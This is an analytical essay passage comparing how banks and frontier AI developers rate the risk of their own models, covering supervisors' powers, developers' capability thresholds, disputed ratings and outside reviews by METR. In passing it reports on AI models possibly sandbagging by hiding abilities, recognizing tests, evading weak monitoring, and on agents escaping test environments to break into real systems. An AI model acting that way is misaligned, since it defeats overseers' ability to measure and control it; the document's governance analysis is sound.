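In the UK, an examiner could test the property model's tier against the supervisor's principles in SS1/23 as well as the bank's policy. Under those principles, validators should reassess tiers independently, so the examiner could ask why they had missed the loss reserve. The principles are expectations, not binding rules, but the Prudential Regulation Authority has made no promise like the American one to refrain from criticism. It can also require a bank to pay for a review by outside experts.

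The UK supervisor has also looked at model ratings. In 2025 it compared policies with inventories and found AI models rated lower than a firm's own policy required. A US examiner might now have to deliver such a finding as an observation. But the UK principles apply only to banks with permission to use internal capital models, so they don't cover many smaller UK banks.

Canada is extending its rules on models while the United States cuts back. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canadian banks and insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline covers all federally regulated financial institutions, whereas the 2017 version applied only to those that take deposits. The supervisor expects institutions to rate each model's risk and match their controls to the rating.

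The Canadian definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. A Canadian bank that replaces a credit model with a language model will therefore have to rate the new tool, whereas the US model risk guidance does not cover such a tool. Examiners have not begun to apply the Canadian guideline. As in the UK, its effectiveness will depend on how often they check the basis for banks' ratings.

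### The EU's power to reclassify

EU supervisors can overrule a bank's classification directly, though only for changes to the models used to set capital requirements. When a bank gives advance notice of a change it considers less than material, the supervisor has two months to reclassify the change as material, in which case the bank needs permission to make it. The supervisor only has to find that the bank chose the wrong category, whereas a US examiner would generally have to prove that the change would harm the bank.

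If a bank puts a change in the lowest category, it can start using the change before the supervisor has seen it, because it reports changes in that category only afterwards.

The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), which contains the draft standard on splitting, would give supervisors more evidence for this decision. The bank's internal validation function would have to assess the category of each change. The bank would also have to explain the reason for the change, including whether it corrects a fault and who found the fault, and show how it affects the ranking of borrowers and their distribution across risk grades. A supervisor could then notice that a supposedly minor change had moved thousands of borrowers into safer grades.

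The EBA would also require a bank to notify its supervisor two months before dropping a validation test without replacing it, or lowering the pass mark. The bank could report making a test stricter afterwards. The same approach would suit tiering policies. A bank could tell its examiners before raising the cut-off for Tier 1, but wait until the next examination to report lowering it.

The EBA does not apply this approach to the bank's policy for classifying changes. A bank must currently give notice before it alters that policy, but under the draft it would report alterations only after making them. It could therefore loosen the policy and classify several changes under it before the supervisor objected.

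### Has correction become more likely?

No supervisor publishes how many ratings it corrects, so the answers below are inferences from the rules. The cost is to the bank, not to the model's owner.

| Regime | Chance that a supervisor corrects a low rating | Cost to the bank of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| US, traditional models | Lower | Lower |
| US, generative and agentic AI | Probably higher, from a low starting point | Unclear |
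| UK, banks with internal capital models | Higher | Probably higher |
| Canada | Should rise from May 2027 | Should rise from May 2027 |
| EU, changes to credit risk capital models | Could go either way under the draft | Lower |

The EU is the hardest to judge. Under the draft, fewer changes would need permission, so supervisors would have more time to question banks' classifications but also more notices to read within two months. For banks that the ECB supervises, having a change reclassified as material now causes less delay, because since October they have been able to use many materially changed models soon after applying.

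Examiners probably have little direct effect on an individual model owner in the United States. An examiner who looks at ten of the invented bank's 400 models in one visit covers only 2.5% of them. Most of the chance of being caught, p in the owner's calculation, comes from the second line.

The indirect effect could be larger. Banks that feared criticism from examiners had a reason to pay for validators and support them in disputes with the business. If senior managers now cut those teams, p will fall for every model, including the 390 that the examiner would never have opened. It is too early to tell whether this is happening, because ProSight's 2026 survey closed before the agencies issued SR 26-2.

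## What does this predict for AI developers who classify their own systems?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also rate how dangerous those systems are, and the rating determines which safeguards each system needs. Three of them, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), publish their rating rules. If people who rate their own work generally favour ratings that bring fewer requirements, these companies should too. Outsiders can check this more easily than they can at banks, because the companies publish their rules, most revisions to them and many of the ratings.

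### The thresholds and who applies them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

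Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI systems that can help people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers systems that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe more likely.

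The last threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, normal progress multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 in a year. At double the speed, a year would bring two years of progress and multiply those resources by 81.

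Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that competitors already create.

One of Anthropic's duties depends on how it rates its own models. When a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must get an outside review of the report. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. A low rating therefore lets Anthropic avoid a compulsory outside review, much as a low tier lets a bank's model owner avoid a full validation.

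Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before a broad release. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the latest version is an improvement, but that its governance section is thin and relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

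At OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who decide how a system is classified are also responsible for the company's commercial success, whereas at a bank, someone outside the business usually settles a disputed tier.

### Four predictions

If developers respond to this incentive as some bank staff do, four things should happen:

1. Developers will use labels such as "preview" or "not frontier" to avoid the duties that come with a major release.
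2. They will read vague thresholds narrowly when a launch is close.
3. They will loosen thresholds as their models approach them.
4. Outside reviewers will be less confident than developers that the risk is low.

The known cases can't show how often any of this happens. Critics publicise suspicious decisions and companies publicise cautious ones, so a simple count would mostly measure which side got more publicity. The timing of a decision and its cost to the developer are more informative.

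### "Not a frontier model"

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model and was less intelligent than o3, for which OpenAI had published a system card.

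Heidecke's argument is reasonable, since a weaker model of a familiar kind probably adds little danger. But OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so customers had GPT-4.1 before they could read o3's system card. In May OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's safety results on a new web page.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and soon let people use it for free. It published the model card about three weeks after the release. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental" and said it would publish a card when the model became generally available. That summer, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and had tested the model.

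Calling the model "experimental" didn't change who could use it, so the label was a poor reason to delay the card. Similarly, "pilot" is a poor description of a credit model that already decides most applications. Still, Google published the card two months before general availability, earlier than its own explanation required.

Other releases go against the prediction. Anthropic published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, although it called the model a preview and gave only selected organisations access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2. Anthropic's policy requires it to report on an internal model only if it decides that the model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, or if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

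In the two 2025 cases, companies used labels to justify publishing late or not at all, but neither case shows that the company chose the label for that purpose.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also accepted a more limited launch. At first it withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and it restricted the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals.

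So far this contradicts the second prediction, because OpenAI resolved its doubt in favour of the higher rating. But there was a dispute about what that rating required. Five days after the launch, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without the safeguards its framework calls for when a model has High cybersecurity risk. Those safeguards are meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

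OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said the framework required the safeguards only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model.

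The same system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on long-running tasks that involve research, tools and complex execution. A model could do that and still fall short of long-range autonomy, depending on how OpenAI defines the term. But OpenAI clarified an ambiguous rule in the launch document, in a way that removed a requirement for the model it was launching, which fits the prediction. In OpenAI's favour, it published its interpretation before anyone complained, unlike a model owner who leaves a use off a form.

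California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gave the complaint a legal basis. The law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

A law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework still includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. Separate documents may simply make compliance easier to follow, but they could also make the more demanding promises harder to enforce.

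In July, after the February complaint, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models.

### When developers chose the higher rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of security measures and limits on misuse. The company applied them as a precaution. It had not concluded that the model crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

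OpenAI made a similar choice that July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was planning as though any new model might pose a High risk. It has also treated later models as High in biology.

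These cases are as strong evidence against the second prediction as the Codex dispute is for it. In each, the developer was uncertain near a launch and chose the more demanding category. EU law requires banks to do the same when they are unsure how to classify a change to a capital model.

However, both companies had prepared for the higher rating. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it released Opus 4. OpenAI set out its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent. This preparation had already reduced S, the model owner's saving from a low rating, because the higher rating no longer meant a long delay.

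Developers with this incentive would therefore classify their systems cautiously when the required safeguards are ready and read their rules narrowly when they are not. The Codex case may fit this pattern, since the disputed safeguards were of a different kind from those OpenAI had already put in place. But outsiders don't know whether the disputed safeguards were unready or OpenAI sincerely thought they were unnecessary.

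### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Anthropic is the easiest company to test on this point, and also the easiest to criticise, because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy, and companies that log their revisions less fully leave less evidence.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the level set for autonomous replication triggers more tests, not automatic safeguards | Looser |
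| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Stricter |
| March 2025 | It adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise on safeguards and starts regular risk reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| July 2026 | Automation doesn't count as crossing the research threshold if overall progress stays steady | Looser |

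The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic made the standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it. Opus 4 is therefore evidence on both sides, since Anthropic also applied a stricter standard than it was sure it needed.

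On February 10, 2026, Anthropic ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, only a much higher one for replacing all researchers or doubling the speed of progress.

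The consequences of crossing a threshold changed too. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds or the required safeguards were already in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now says it can't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

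Even with the rewrite, Anthropic did some of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required. A model that crossed this threshold needed a written case on the risk of misalignment, meaning that it might pursue goals its developers never intended. The company had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day it judged the model to be below the threshold.

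The July revision considered a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools doubled it, leaving the overall speed unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold for automated research, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. A revision in April had similarly specified that "doubling" meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is probably easier, since twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic called the April change a clarification and said in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

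A rival explanation is that developers learn what a threshold should mean only when models get close to it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to treat a plainly risky model as if it had crossed one. On this view, the written rule matters less than the company's judgement at the time. This might lead to good decisions, but outsiders have little to check a company against if it changes the rule whenever the rule would constrain it.

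If developers revised their thresholds only because they had learned more, some revisions should make a nearby threshold stricter. In Anthropic's log, the two clear additions concerned abilities that still seemed some way off, while changes made close to a threshold mostly made it harder to cross or its requirements easier to meet. This pattern fits the prediction, but half a dozen changes at one company can't establish it.

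OpenAI and Google offer less evidence. OpenAI reduced its levels to High and Critical in April 2025. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity is vague and depends on "automating" attacks, even though AI might help people enormously before it automates anything. Google, by contrast, announced an additional kind of threshold, tracked capability levels, for certain domains in an April 2026 update to the page on its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025).

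The best counterexample is Anthropic, which had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold. On November 10, 2026, it told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It could have revised the definition again instead.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card in which it said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) is much less forgiving and discusses the system card's account under a heading about readers "being gaslit".

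The two statements also leave it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. The requirement applies to a report that covers a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic has met the threshold but no particular model has crossed it, the company could argue that the duty has not begun. It has been seeking outside reviews voluntarily.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments.

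| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Evidence generally clear, but some analysis missing |
| May 2026 | Automated research | Very low | The report did not adequately support the rating |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Probably right, but the report could not rule out misalignment |
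| November 2026 | Automated research | Low | Right, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) goes against the prediction. The reviewers had unredacted drafts and other private material, and they accepted Anthropic's conclusion. Five months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still found most of the evidence clearly presented.

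In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Claude had become too good for the tests meant to measure this ability, so its scores no longer showed how close it was to the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based its rating mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They may have known the model best, but they worked for the company that benefited from a low rating, much like the model owners who fill in a bank's tiering questionnaires. After the review, Anthropic planned changes to its public report, and METR issued an updated review to cover them.

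In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

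Anthropic had been open about some of this. It had raised its own misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, and had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that left METR's conclusions intact.

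Lower confidence among outsiders is weak evidence that a developer is biased, because people who see less of the evidence should be less certain even if the developer is honest. If the developer is honest, more access should bring the two sides closer together. In October, more access moved them further apart on one point. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

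METR then got much better access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement over whether the models were below that threshold is closer to a dispute about tiers.

The public can't check which side of this disagreement is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds. METR adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were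 very uncertain.

### Self-classification in European law

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of these areas if it doesn't pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. A system can qualify if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, looks for deviations from past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether it qualifies, but can't claim the exemption for a system that profiles individuals.

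A provider has much the same incentive as the model owner who calls a credit model "advisory". To limit this, the law requires providers to document why a system is exempt before they sell it, and to register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the amendments that Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 kept it. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules for these uses until December 2, 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption.

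Under Article 80, a national authority with good reason to think an exempted system is high-risk can evaluate it and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules. It needs proof of intent only for that fine, so it can correct a classification without proving why it was wrong. The database helps the authority find doubtful claims, but a system never appears there if its provider says it isn't in a sensitive area at all, like a bank's tool that someone has removed from the model inventory.

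Developers may also be able to classify an activity as research. After AI agents escaped test environments in 2026 and broke into real companies' systems, some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covered the tests, The Next Web reported in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The argument depends on whether an accident counts as real-world testing, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect reliable data. A developer that meant to stay inside a simulation can say it never ran such a test. A regulator can answer that an exemption for laboratory work shouldn't cover harm outside the laboratory. The developer's case is weaker for a model already on sale, because that part of the exemption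 ends when the model reaches the market.

### New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that relies on employers to classify their own hiring tools. Employers that use automated tools to choose candidates must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define that narrowly. A score counts, for example, if the employer relies on it alone or gives it more weight than any other criterion. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with other factors can conclude that it needs no audit.

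Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 of them, fewer than 5%, and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Some of the other employers probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Employers don't have to publish that decision, so the researchers couldn't distinguish compliance from evasion.

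New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They called them potential because a website can't show how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

These figures are the best evidence of what happens when a law lets companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks closely. They are less useful for predicting how Anthropic or OpenAI will behave, because thousands of people notice when a leading AI model is released without a system card, far more than look for one employer's missing audit.

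### Where the analogy with banks fails

A large bank may tier hundreds of models, but a leading AI developer releases only a few major ones a year. That is too few for most of the statistical checks a bank could use, such as testing whether models cluster just below a threshold or re-rating a random sample. But outsiders can study each release closely. Critics challenged OpenAI's reading of its framework within five days, while a false answer on a bank's tiering form may go unread for years. Publicity therefore raises p, the chance of correction in the model owner's calculation, at least for facts the developer publishes.

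Measurement is much weaker for AI than for banks. A bank's reviewer can look up a loan balance in the ledger. METR measures an AI model partly by the length of the tasks, in human working hours, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a threshold fell anywhere in that range, an honest developer could put the model on either side. It is therefore harder to notice when a developer under-rates a model, or to accuse the developer of doing so.

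AI developers also often lack a second line that can overrule the business. Anthropic has some substitutes. It gives the full risk report to at least 200 employees, accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance, and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is closer to an examiner's comparison of several banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and proposes laws that would require audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. It says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. None of these people can set Anthropic's rating the way a head of model risk can set a model's tier.

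A high rating can also help an AI developer sell its product, whereas a bank doesn't attract customers by putting its loss model in Tier 1. A company that calls its model dangerously good at finding security flaws also tells buyers that the model is powerful. Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met its research threshold. In doing so, it warned investors of a risk, protected itself against claims that it had hidden the risk, and implied that its technology was advancing very fast.

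Developers may therefore be tempted to rate a model too high when the extra safeguards cost little, and too low when they would delay a launch. A high rating that requires only cheap safeguards is thus weaker evidence of candour than it would be at a bank. Caution is more convincing when it is expensive. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement may have impressed some investors, but the company gives up sales for as long as the pause lasts.
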